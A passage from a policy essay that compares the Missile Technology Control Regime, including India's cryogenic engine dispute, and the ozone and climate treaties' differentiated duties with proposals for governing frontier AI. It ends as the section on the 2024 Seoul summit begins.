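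The negotiators chose 500 kilograms as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as the strategic distance in the smallest region where nuclear war seemed likely. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), they mainly had the Middle East in mind.

A satellite launcher has to accelerate its cargo to nearly eight kilometres per second, and an intercontinental missile has to reach almost the same speed. Both need powerful engines, stages that separate cleanly and precise guidance. The licensing officer sees an engine and a certificate stating that it is for satellites, and nothing about the engine can confirm the certificate. Even an honest buyer may change its plans ten years later. (An officer licensing AI chips has a similar problem.)

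According to Bowen, the Americans needed about 18 months to persuade the other six governments that missile controls would fail unless they also covered space launchers. Those governments were worried about relations with developing countries and joint space projects. The guidelines still state that the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs", provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. This condition removes most of the reassurance, since the MTCR itself describes launcher and missile technology as virtually identical.

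India had given the Americans some reason for concern. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who directed India's first satellite launcher, moved to the defence ministry's laboratories in the early 1980s to run the missile programme. The Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used a first stage derived from that launcher. Sood objects that the missiles belonged to the defence ministry, while the regime cut off foreign cooperation with the civilian Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO). That is true, but people and designs had still moved between the two agencies.

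### The cryogenic engines

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must stay extremely cold. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. ISRO wanted one for the top stage of a rocket that could place communications satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up.

The government told the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, that ISRO had tested a small cryogenic engine of its own in 1989 (Lok Sabha, 1993). ISRO had also looked into buying a proven stage from the United States or France, according to a later answer (Lok Sabha, *Cryogenic Engine*, 2000). In January 1991 it signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency, for two flight-ready stages, an option on three more, and the technology to make them in India. It hoped to have its rocket ready in five years.

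The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion article by an Indian writer, blames ISRO for not checking the MTCR's control list first. The list covers engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Soviet engine had a thrust of 7.5 tonnes, or about 73,500 newtons, and could burn for nearly 13 minutes on 12.5 tonnes of propellant. Its total impulse was therefore about 56 million newton-seconds, some fifty times the threshold. S. Chandrashekar, who worked on launchers at ISRO's headquarters, later said he had been convinced that American sanctions were inevitable and that the failing Soviet Union would give way, but that nobody in ISRO would listen.

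Russia had inherited the contract by the time the US imposed sanctions on 11 May 1992. In *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), the US State Department announced a two-year ban on licensed American exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and government contracts with them. The department offered to consider lifting the ban if the two organisations ended the deal. Neither India nor Russia belonged to the regime, although Russia had agreed to abide by its guidelines.

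India said the engines were for satellites. *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (Scherr, 1992) quotes the reply of State Department spokesman Richard Boucher: "There's no way to draw the line between peaceful and non-peaceful purposes." The restrictions therefore had to depend on the technology rather than its intended use. All the regime's members had concluded that the sale broke the guidelines, but an American official did not know whether any other member would impose penalties. The sanctions were imposed under American law, although the guidelines came from seven governments and those that joined them later.

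Washington also offered Russia something better than the Indian contract. If Russia cancelled the technology transfer, it would gain access to the commercial launch market and a part in the international space station. Russia's note to the Indian ambassador on 16 July 1993 cited unforeseen circumstances. Yuri Koptev, who had led the Russian negotiators, was more direct with his own parliament, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). He said that good relations with the Americans would bring in about $600 million against $350 million from India, and that cancelling would remove a potential competitor to both Russia and the United States in launching satellites. (The Week puts the contract at only $120 million, which would make the choice easier still.)

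Koptev's remark is the strongest evidence that the control served commercial interests. But it establishes Russia's motive better than America's, and he was defending an unpopular decision to politicians who wanted to hear that it paid. The revised deal also counts against a purely commercial reading. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Russia agreed to sell India seven engines, four at first and three later, without the technology to make them. India thus got more finished engines than it had first ordered. The United States would have had little reason to tolerate this if it only wanted to keep India out of the satellite business, but would have found it acceptable if it feared the spread of production methods, which the regime's members restrict most severely. The deal also left India dependent on Russian engines until it could build its own.

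### What Indians concluded

In the upper house on 5 August 1993, the opposition member Yashwant Sinha called the affair a "national humiliation" and American conduct "international gangsterism", according to Rajya Sabha's *Re. Indo-Russian Cryogenic Rocket Contract* (1993). He also attacked the finance minister, Manmohan Singh, who was opening India's economy to the world at the time. A former foreign secretary, S. K. Singh, had already asked who the Americans were "to say they will have missiles and nobody else will", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* reported in 1992. S. K. Singh was objecting both to the messenger and to the unequal rule.

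Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* (1993) reported that ISRO staff were confident they could develop the cryogenic engine themselves, and that some scientists claimed they already had the Russian drawings. India's geostationary rocket first flew in 2001 with a Russian upper stage, and an Indian cryogenic stage first succeeded in January 2014, about twenty years after the article.

Meanwhile, India's missile programme went ahead. Critics such as The Wire point out that a cryogenic engine takes days to fuel and load, too long for a weapon that must fire at short notice, and that India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel. The Americans could answer that knowledge of guidance and staging applies to any rocket. Even so, the denial probably delayed India's communications satellites much more than its missiles.

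In March 1994 the government told parliament about Washington's conditions for lifting the sanctions. According to Rajya Sabha's *US Pre-conditions on ISRO* (1994), India had to give up importing the production technology, assure Russia that it would use the engines only for satellites, and commit to missile export controls consistent with the regime's guidelines. The minister replied that India would exercise self-restraint in exporting such technology but had reservations about "adhoc and discriminatory export controls". India was thus willing to follow much of the regime's guidance for exporters while refusing to endorse the regime. Brazil similarly accepted nuclear inspectors years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

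### Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

The regime had also targeted three other countries. All three joined within a decade of its founding, on very different terms.

Argentina described its Condor II rocket, with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres, as a satellite launcher. In July 1988 American intelligence revealed a plan to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. Many of the suppliers were West European firms from member states of the regime, and others came from Sweden and Switzerland, which were not members. Condor II is the best argument for treating launchers as missiles, because its peaceful purpose was largely a cover story. The three partners abandoned the project in 1990.

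Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s but kept its satellite launcher, and it joined the regime in 1995 after winning American technical help with the launcher, according to Aaron Karp in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*. Speier had warned against this bargain while the United States was considering it. Karp, writing in 2012 on the regime's 25th anniversary, thinks such deals were the basis of its success. South Africa got no such concession. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, records that the United States would support South Africa's entry only if it ended its launcher programme.

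| Country | Rockets above the threshold that it gave up | Rockets above the threshold that it kept | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Condor II | None | 1993 |
| Brazil | Two missile programmes | Satellite launcher, with American help | 1995 |
| South Africa | Ballistic missile and satellite launcher | None | 1995 |
| India | None | Missiles and satellite launchers | 2016 |

The regime alone does not explain why Argentina, Brazil and South Africa pulled back from their missile programmes. All three had new governments or were getting them, their regions had become safer, and none had an enemy like Pakistan or China on its border. Egypt, Argentina's partner in its missile project, was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. South Africa in the early 1990s was also eager to rejoin the world economy after years of sanctions, so it had little room to bargain as Brazil did.

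### India's entry in 2016

Sood writes that in the 1970s and 1980s India saw the supplier clubs as a way to deny technology and as another form of neo-colonialism. In 2016 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, although most of what it had called discriminatory remained. The United States was still the leading member, the regime still counted space launchers as missiles, and its guidelines still did not limit the missiles of the countries that wrote them.

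India's relation to the rule was quite different. According to Sood, Indian officials had watched China help Pakistan's missile and nuclear programmes, and had found that chemicals from Indian companies were reaching Iran and Iraq, where armies had used chemical weapons. India issued its first list of controlled chemicals in 1993 and a much broader export list in 2000, and passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in 2005. That July it promised President George W. Bush that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines, as part of the agreement that led to the nuclear suppliers' exemption of 2008. By then Sinha, who had spoken of gangsterism, was a former foreign minister who had overseen an earlier stage of India's rapprochement with Washington.

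India also got better terms than the others. The members admitted it without asking it to give up any missiles, just as they had admitted France and Russia. Membership brings no formal right to buy anything, but it has had practical uses. Russia and India had kept the range of BrahMos, their joint cruise missile, at 290 kilometres, just under the regime's threshold, and extended it after India joined. In 2023, as Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted, the United States began reviewing satellite exports to members case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Members admit newcomers by consensus, so India can now also veto the entry of Pakistan and China.

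This history makes it unlikely that India objected to the United States as such. But India's opinion of the Americans had also improved after they lifted sanctions and spent three years winning it the nuclear exemption, so the messenger may still have mattered. The case shows that India could come to trust the same messenger when the two countries' interests converged, and that it then found an unequal rule acceptable from the privileged side. Chaurasiya (2024), in *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime*, still gives India's view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as "disarming the unarmed", a criticism that applies almost as well to the club India has joined.

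### Whether the regime slowed missile programmes

Bowen concluded in 1997 that the regime had dramatically slowed the spread of missiles by making them more expensive and more politically damaging to build. Karp's figures are consistent with this. About a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and in 2012 he counted four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan.

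Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, an adviser to two UN expert panels on missiles, judged the regime much less favorably on its 20th anniversary. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, published in Arms Control Today, he accepts that the embargo contributed to the strongest successes but thinks domestic change and calmer regions contributed at least as much. He also doubts that the members kept their own rules. The missile technology suppliers that Iraq declared to the United Nations in 2002 included nine American companies, seven British and one French.

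Sidhu also thinks the regime may have encouraged some of the programmes it opposed, by giving them a patriotic justification. One official reason for India's missile programme was to reduce its vulnerability to embargoes. He mentions the burst of tests after 1987, including India's Prithvi in 1988 and Agni in 1989. The timing is weak evidence, because India had launched the programme in 1983, before anyone outside the G7 knew of the talks. The embargo more plausibly helped Indian scientists defend their budgets than prompted the programme.

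Mistry (2003), in *Beyond the MTCR*, concludes that such controls can weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot ultimately prevent it from building missiles. That fits the cases better than either stronger claim. Argentina and South Africa had other reasons to stop, and the controls made stopping easier. India and Pakistan had strong reasons to continue and did so despite the higher cost.

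The founders' self-interest may have made the controls work better. Bowen notes that a common list kept any one G7 country from gaining a commercial advantage over the others. A French company would be unlikely to turn down an order if it expected a German company to take it. But the founders gave up little security, since the guidelines did not restrict their own arsenals, and the United States went on supplying Britain with submarine-launched missiles.

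### The quarrel over peaceful uses

Fifteen Western countries formed the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from legally traded ingredients. The group caused a longer argument because diplomats in Geneva were already drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would ban the weapons for everybody. Once the convention took effect in 1997, critics asked why states that had accepted it and its inspectors should still face a Western export list.

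Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, especially Iran, have argued that the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group are inconsistent with the treaties on the same weapons. Defenders reply that a small group can add a chemical to its list quickly, while changing a treaty takes years, and that the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. These are good reasons to have a list, but they don't justify excluding buyers from decisions about what goes on it. India eventually ended its own exclusion from the Australia Group by joining in 2018.

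China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution on "peaceful uses", meaning civilian uses of technologies that also have military ones. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), the resolution had 27 sponsors, including Pakistan, Algeria, Ethiopia, Cuba and Zimbabwe. Russia was also a sponsor, even though it belongs to the missile regime and helped found the nuclear one. India, Brazil, South Africa and Argentina, which the missile regime once targeted, did not sponsor the resolution.

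The UN General Assembly adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China won, but with the support of only about 40 per cent of the UN's members. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, so at least 40 of them did not vote for a text that took up one of their oldest grievances. Some may have valued their relations with Washington more, and some may have distrusted China as a messenger. China had applied to join the missile regime, and the United States vetoed its application in 2004. In 2016 China used the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule to keep India out.

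The resolution led to the United Nations report *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), which collects governments' views, including on undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The Assembly adopted a second resolution on the subject on 7 December 2022, but neither the resolutions nor the report obliged any supplier to issue a licence.

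Pakistan joined another Chinese statement in 2023. In the *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, from Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva, its delegate asked governments to regulate dual-use technology within the UN and "in inclusive multilateral settings". The delegate also called for guardrails on military AI and asked whether humans would continue to hold the "off switch". Pakistan was therefore asking for controls on AI and opposing closed supplier clubs three years before its foreign minister addressed the Security Council, and before anyone had asked it to accept a pause.

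### Reapers become aircraft

The United States has since loosened the missile regime for its own exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports that in July 2020, after years of lobbying by American manufacturers, the Trump administration announced it would unilaterally reinterpret the rules to speed up sales of large drones. The Biden administration kept the change. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports the way it reviews fighter aircraft exports. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Reuters, 2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

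A Reaper can carry well over 500 kilograms for well over 300 kilometres, so it belongs in Category I by the test that Boucher applied to India's engines. There is still a respectable case for the change. Ford (2020), the official responsible, defended the first reinterpretation in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a way of applying the presumption of denial to one subcategory of drones. A Reaper is slow and fairly easy to shoot down, which makes it a poor way to deliver a nuclear bomb. The regime has also never covered piloted aircraft, which can deliver one very well and which its founders already sold in large quantities. An American official explained in 1987 that effective controls on aircraft were not feasible in a market that had existed for decades and was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

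The guidelines let each government decide on its own licences, so Washington broke no legal promise. It also didn't deny anyone technology, since the main beneficiaries were buyers outside the club. But in 1992 Russia had also judged for itself that selling cryogenic engines to India was harmless, and the United States punished both parties. A foreign ministry that remembers this has good reason to conclude that the United States applies the list more strictly to other countries' sales than to its own.

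Some American analysts want to go further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as "part of the solution". On 13 August 2026 the Commerce Department also relaxed its controls on commercial drones, because the administration thought the controls were hurting American competitiveness without doing much for security. The White House announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026).

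## Who pays: differentiated duties in the ozone and climate treaties

Members of the missile and nuclear supplier clubs expected countries such as India to go without a technology, and offered nothing in return unless a government could bargain as Brazil's did. Since the 1980s, environmental negotiators have offered more through differentiated duties, which vary with a state's means and its past contribution to a problem. These duties are lightest for the poorest states, whereas those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty are lightest for its most powerful members. The ozone and climate treaties therefore show how former colonies respond when the usual messengers propose unequal rules that favour the former colonies.

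### Equal shares of the air

Indira Gandhi made most of the case for differentiated duties before any treaty contained them, in a June 1972 speech reprinted as *Looking back at Stockholm 1972*. Speaking as India's prime minister at the UN's first conference on the environment, she said that the riches and labour of colonised countries had helped to industrialise the West. Western governments, she said, now warned the poor "against their own methods". She argued that each additional inhabitant of a rich country depleted resources and polluted as much as many additional Asians, Africans or Latin Americans. She also feared that rich governments would bring the environment into their trade policies, and that a few companies or nations would turn the fight against pollution into a business.

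Indira Gandhi's best-known line was the question "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" The Wire points out that later writers turned it into a statement that poverty is the greatest polluter. She meant that India could not keep people out of its forests if they had no other livelihood. She did not claim that India was innocent, and thought it served "little purpose" to apportion blame.

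The Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) calculated how responsibility for global warming should be divided among countries in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They were responding to the World Resources Institute (WRI), a Washington research group that had ranked China fourth and India fifth among contributors to global warming. They called the idea that such countries must share the blame "environmental colonialism".

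The dispute was about natural sinks, the oceans, plants and soils that absorb part of what people emit. On the figures both sides used, people released 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, of which the sinks absorbed 17,500 million and 13,600 million stayed in the air. WRI divided this remainder in proportion to each country's emissions, which in effect gave the biggest emitters the biggest share of the sinks. Agarwal and Narain divided the sinks equally among all people and blamed a country only for what it emitted beyond its people's share. They then credited the unused shares of countries like India to the countries that had exceeded theirs.

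An imaginary world of two countries shows how much the method matters. Its sinks absorb 850 million tonnes a year, one tonne for each of its 850 million people.

| | Populous country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 million | 50 million |
| Emissions | 800 million tonnes | 400 million tonnes |
| Emissions per person | 1 tonne | 8 tonnes |
| Cut needed if countries share the sinks by emissions | 233 million tonnes | 117 million tonnes |
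| Cut needed if people share the sinks equally | None | 350 million tonnes |

Both methods start from the same emissions and cut them by 350 million tonnes, but the populous country makes two-thirds of the cuts under the first method, while the rich country makes all of them under the second.

On the real figures, WRI's method credited the United States with 2,519 million tonnes of natural absorption and India with 604 million. Equal shares per person would have given the United States about 830 million and India about 2,800 million, when India emitted little more than 1,000 million. India and China both dropped out of the top fifteen. The developed countries' share of the blame rose from 52.6 to 67 per cent, according to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*. The method did not favour every former colony, though. Brazil moved up from third place to second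 because of the clearing of the Amazon, and Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire and Laos entered the list. (Agarwal and Narain thought WRI had greatly overstated Brazil's deforestation by treating one exceptional year as typical.)

Using more of the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon does not seem to entitle a country to a larger share of it, so the Indian method seems the better way to assign blame. But blame does not settle whose emissions have to be limited. WRI's president, Gus Speth, had pointed out that global emissions would grow by 28 per cent if China and India rose to the world average per person, and by 68 per cent if they matched France. Both sides could be right, since the problem could not be solved without India even though India had done little to cause it.

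The formula also suited India, its inventors' home country, which still emits only about two tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, less than half the world average. It no longer suits China, which now emits more per person than the European Union.

### The ozone treaty before and after London

The first big test of differentiated duties concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit CFCs. China took part in the conference and India sent observers, but neither signed.

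The grace period for poorer countries, which accounts of what happened next often credit for the change, was already in the UN Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987). A developing country could take each step ten years later than the rich countries as long as its yearly use of the chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. Countries that stayed out also faced a threat, since members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year of the treaty taking effect. The text was vague about money, with members undertaking to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes.

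That was not enough for India or China. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, writes that the developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs. China already had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Growing demand in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled the world's 1986 production even if all four had kept to the treaty. The two holdouts therefore had a strong bargaining position as well as a strong grievance.

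The members met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 and rewrote the bargain.

| | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries' duty | Halve their use of CFCs by 1998–99 | End it by 2000 |
| Poorer countries' delay | Ten years, below 0.3 kg per person | The same |
| Trade in CFCs with non-members | Ban on imports | Ban on imports, and on all exports from 1993 |
| Money | A promise to "facilitate" aid | A fund of $160 million for 1991–93, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined |
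| Votes needed to tighten the rules | Two-thirds of members, with half of all consumption | Two-thirds of members, with majorities of both rich and poorer countries |

The fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and the money must come on top of other aid. The United States paid a quarter of the first $160 million. Seven poorer and seven richer countries ran the fund's committee. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) also made the duties of the poorer members depend in practice on the money. If a poorer country could not comply because the finance or technology had not arrived, it could notify the other members, who had to meet to consider the matter before starting proceedings against it.

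According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese colleague promised to recommend it at home. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009).

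India's response to the ozone treaty is the strongest historical evidence that terms matter more than the messenger's identity. India rejected the original terms but accepted new ones within about three years, although much the same rich countries promoted both. Britain, India's former ruler, hosted the 1990 London meeting, and its prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, opened it with an offer of at least $9 million.

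The record of early members also suggests that India and China stayed out for economic reasons rather than because of colonial memory. Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya joined the Montreal Protocol by the end of 1988, Ghana and Malaysia in 1989, and Brazil in March 1990, all before there was any fund. Five of the seven had been under British rule, and they should have stayed out too if colonial memory had made a British and American cause unacceptable. India and China had far larger future markets at stake and far more to gain by waiting.

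The first of three weaknesses in the evidence is that more than the price changed. Poorer countries also gained votes, and the rich ones doubled their own planned cuts, the kind of sacrifice that makes a messenger easier to believe. An Indian official might have concluded in 1990 that the British were serious after all, and the record contains no way to separate that change of mind from the effect of the money.

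Pfluger argues that payments worked only because trade sanctions backed them. The threat of sanctions alone had not persuaded India or China, which both refused to join the 1987 protocol that contained it. But India joined about six months before members had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members, so the money may not have been enough without the deadline.

The ozone treaty also required only a small sacrifice. DuPont and other producers complained about the cost of substitutes but developed them fairly quickly, and consumers did not care which refrigerant was used as long as their refrigerators worked. India was weighing a modest industrial conversion that foreigners would pay for, so it would be a mistake to expect the same result from a rule that required India to give up its growth.

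Some people in India were suspicious of the messengers. Officials worried about depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, and critics spoke of "green imperialism". China's government saw a way to protect its exports and gain prestige, and its new environment agency wanted the work. India still joined, a year after China. The difference in attitudes may help to explain the delay, but two-thirds of India's CFC users were also small or informal businesses that its government barely knew how to find.

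Some Indians kept objecting after the deal. Agarwal and Narain called the London sums "paltry", and Agarwal was still criticising the treaty in 1994, when he told Multinational Monitor (1994) that countries should share the environment on principles of entitlement and liability. Donors could pay countries' costs through a fund without accepting either principle. The Indian government settled for having its costs paid, which suggests that it cared less about these principles than its critics did, or was freer to set them aside.

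India then reached the top of the ladder of uptake by closing its factories and ending CFC production in 2008, ahead of its 2010 deadline. The fund still exists, and in 2023 members agreed to replenish it with about $1 billion, the largest amount so far, according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*.

### From Rio to Paris

One large contributor had insisted in London that the fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations, and everyone had climate change in mind. The UN's record does not name the contributor, but it was probably the United States, which Agarwal and Narain accused of agreeing to pay only under European pressure.

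Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a conference in June 1992, says that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". It says that developed countries bear a special responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and the money and technology they command. The first reason resembles a debt, and the second a duty of the well-off to help. American diplomats accepted only the second, and stated formally that the principle implied no liability for the United States and did not reduce what developing countries had to do. Article 3 of the UN climate convention, which governments signed at the same conference, repeats the phrase, adds "and respective capabilities", and says that developed countries should take the lead. It also says that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade.

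The climate convention listed the developed countries in an annex. In 1995 its members agreed that the next treaty would set new limits only for countries on that list. On 25 July 1997 the American Senate resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the United States should not sign any treaty with such limits unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. Negotiators in Kyoto that December nonetheless gave emissions targets only to the industrialised countries, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008–12. President Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

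The Indian government considered the terms fair, but US senators thought they gave competitors an unfair advantage. The senators made the same complaint that Indian diplomats had made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a rule bound their country and exempted a rival. The senators objected just as firmly, although they had no colonial grievance.

Kyoto's binding targets covered a shrinking share of the world's emissions. China, which had no limit on its emissions, passed the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006. The annex listing the countries with limits hardly changed, so South Korea and Singapore grew rich without ever acquiring targets, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty still defines nuclear-weapon states by a 1967 cutoff. Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. By then the countries with binding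 targets produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions. The amendment that created the second period took legal effect only on the period's last day.

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 ended the strict division. Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted an accord under which both rich and developing countries would list their own pledges. Rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, a sum they first reached in 2022. Developing countries were divided. Tuvalu, a former British colony threatened by rising seas, had pressed for a legally binding agreement that would cover the large developing emitters, against the wishes of China and India. A handful of governments, including those of Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, refused to accept a text that a few leaders had written in private, so the conference only "took note" of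 it.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member sets its own target and must report on it, but is not legally bound to meet it. The agreement still differentiates between countries, but in softer wording. Developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts. The final draft said "shall", but American negotiators had the word changed before the conference adopted the agreement by consensus, because a binding duty might have required Senate approval.

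Differentiation thus narrowed the climate treaties' coverage, and dropping most of it led to the loss of binding limits. It is less clear that differentiation explains the American absence. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits only for developed countries, but it also left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although China and India had made the same kind of pledge under it.

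Financing remains unsettled. When the 2024 conference in Baku adopted a goal of $300 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2035, India's delegate called the document an "optical illusion". The ozone fund could promise to cover every agreed extra cost because the costs came to a few hundred million dollars, but nobody has made the same offer for replacing India's coal. Governments also invoke differentiated duties for reasons that have little to do with poverty, as Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters have.

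### A levy at the European border

Gandhi's worry about trade policy has come true in one sense. The European Union requires its own steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser producers to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Its carbon border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), requires importers of the same goods to buy certificates at the price of those permits, so that factories do not move to countries where pollution is free. The levy took effect on 1 January 2026, as Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address CBAM Hurdles, Says Official* (2026) reported.

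European plants still get some of their emissions permits free, but the EU is phasing out the free ones by 2034. Importers get a matching allowance, based on the emissions of efficient plants. An Indian steel mill that burns a lot of coal emits far more than those plants, so its customers must pay for the whole excess from the first year.

India's government says the levy breaks the principle of differentiated duties and restricts trade under cover of climate policy. Das (2026), in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, describes small Indian firms, especially in steel, already facing added costs, reporting burdens and weaker European demand. China, Brazil and South Africa have also objected, and at the 2025 climate conference in Belém governments agreed to hold a series of talks on trade measures. Euronews published *Europe's climate tax risks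 opening a new trade war with India* (2026) three days before the next conference, COP31, opened in Turkey.

The charge that the EU's carbon border levy is merely protectionist looks weak, because the EU charges its own steelmakers the same carbon price and deducts what a foreign producer has already paid at home. The charge of unfairness is much stronger, because the levy gives poorer countries no grace period and most of the revenue will go to the EU's own budget. The Montreal Protocol's trade measure was harsher, an outright ban, yet India ended up inside that treaty. India could escape the ban by joining, with ten extra years to comply and others paying for the conversion.

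The objectors are not all former colonies. Russia brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025, and the United States pressed the EU for concessions. The EU promised the United States additional flexibility, and under the trade deal India concluded with the EU in January 2026, India will get any flexibility that other countries get.

India's practical response has been milder than its speeches. Prokerala's report from an industry meeting, *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026), said the government wants the EU to recognise its new carbon credit scheme and Indian inspectors, and to use benchmarks that better reflect India's energy supply. In October the two sides agreed to cooperate more closely on carbon pricing and monitoring (Webindia123, *India-EU discuss carbon markets, CBAM implementation and technical cooperation*, 2026). Recognition will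 not be simple, because most of an Indian company's emissions carry no price. The company earns credits by beating a target for emissions per tonne of output and buys them if it misses. Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, doubt that this counts as a carbon price that the EU can deduct.

India had begun planning its scheme before the EU levy applied, so the levy can't be the only reason for it. Still, India is denouncing the levy while adapting to it, which fits the conjecture that objections to the messenger matter more in speeches than in costly decisions.

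### Why AI is a different kind of problem

Climate diplomats can argue about who owes what because each country's past emissions can be estimated and added up. Historians can estimate what Britain burned in 1900 from its coal output, and carbon dioxide accumulates and does the same harm per tonne wherever it comes from. Catastrophic risk from AI can't be added up this way because it depends on what a particular model can do and who controls it, and one sufficiently dangerous model could matter more than a thousand weak ones. American companies have trained most of the frontier models so far, but those training runs have not left a total amount of risk that anyone could divide by country. Models whose weights are public come closest, since nobody can recall them. Equal shares per person make little sense either, because there is no known quantity of dangerous models that the world can safely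 absorb.

Carbon dioxide also has far more sources than frontier AI. Almost every country emits it, so a climate treaty eventually has to bind India. Frontier AI has so few developers that a duty to test models falls only on them, without any formula for dividing it, but limits on chips and model weights also burden countries that have built no such models. Agarwal and Narain's complaint about blaming the victim therefore applies much better to those limits than to testing.

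Giving a grace period to any country that could build a frontier model would be dangerous. The ozone layer could tolerate ten more years of Indian CFCs, but if a single model might cause a catastrophe, one exempt builder could defeat the purpose of the rule. The London fund and its double-majority voting would be easier to copy than the grace period, which may be why AI proposals usually offer a share of the benefits instead of an exemption.

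It is also unclear what the AI equivalent of the substitute chemicals would be. Nobody has a harmless replacement for a frontier model the way DuPont had one for CFCs. The closest equivalent is access to someone else's tested model, but a government that accepted it would depend on a foreign supplier, which is what worried Indian officials about the new refrigerants.

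## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Since November 2023, governments have met at four AI summits and signed non-binding declarations. They have not negotiated anything for frontier AI that resembles the ozone fund or its grace periods. Signing a declaration is a weak form of uptake, but dozens of former colonies have signed, and successive hosts presented quite different texts to many of the same governments.

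### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and held it at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The participants agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the companies building such models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and left each government free to classify risks according to its own circumstances.

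The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration included the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Singapore. Britain had once ruled India, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore, but this evidently did not stop them from agreeing that AI might cause a catastrophe, at least when agreeing imposed no obligations. The declaration also included things these governments wanted, such as support for developing countries in building their own AI capacity. Pakistan and South Africa are not among the 28, but their absence is weak evidence of their views because Britain decided whom to invite.

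### Seoul, 2024

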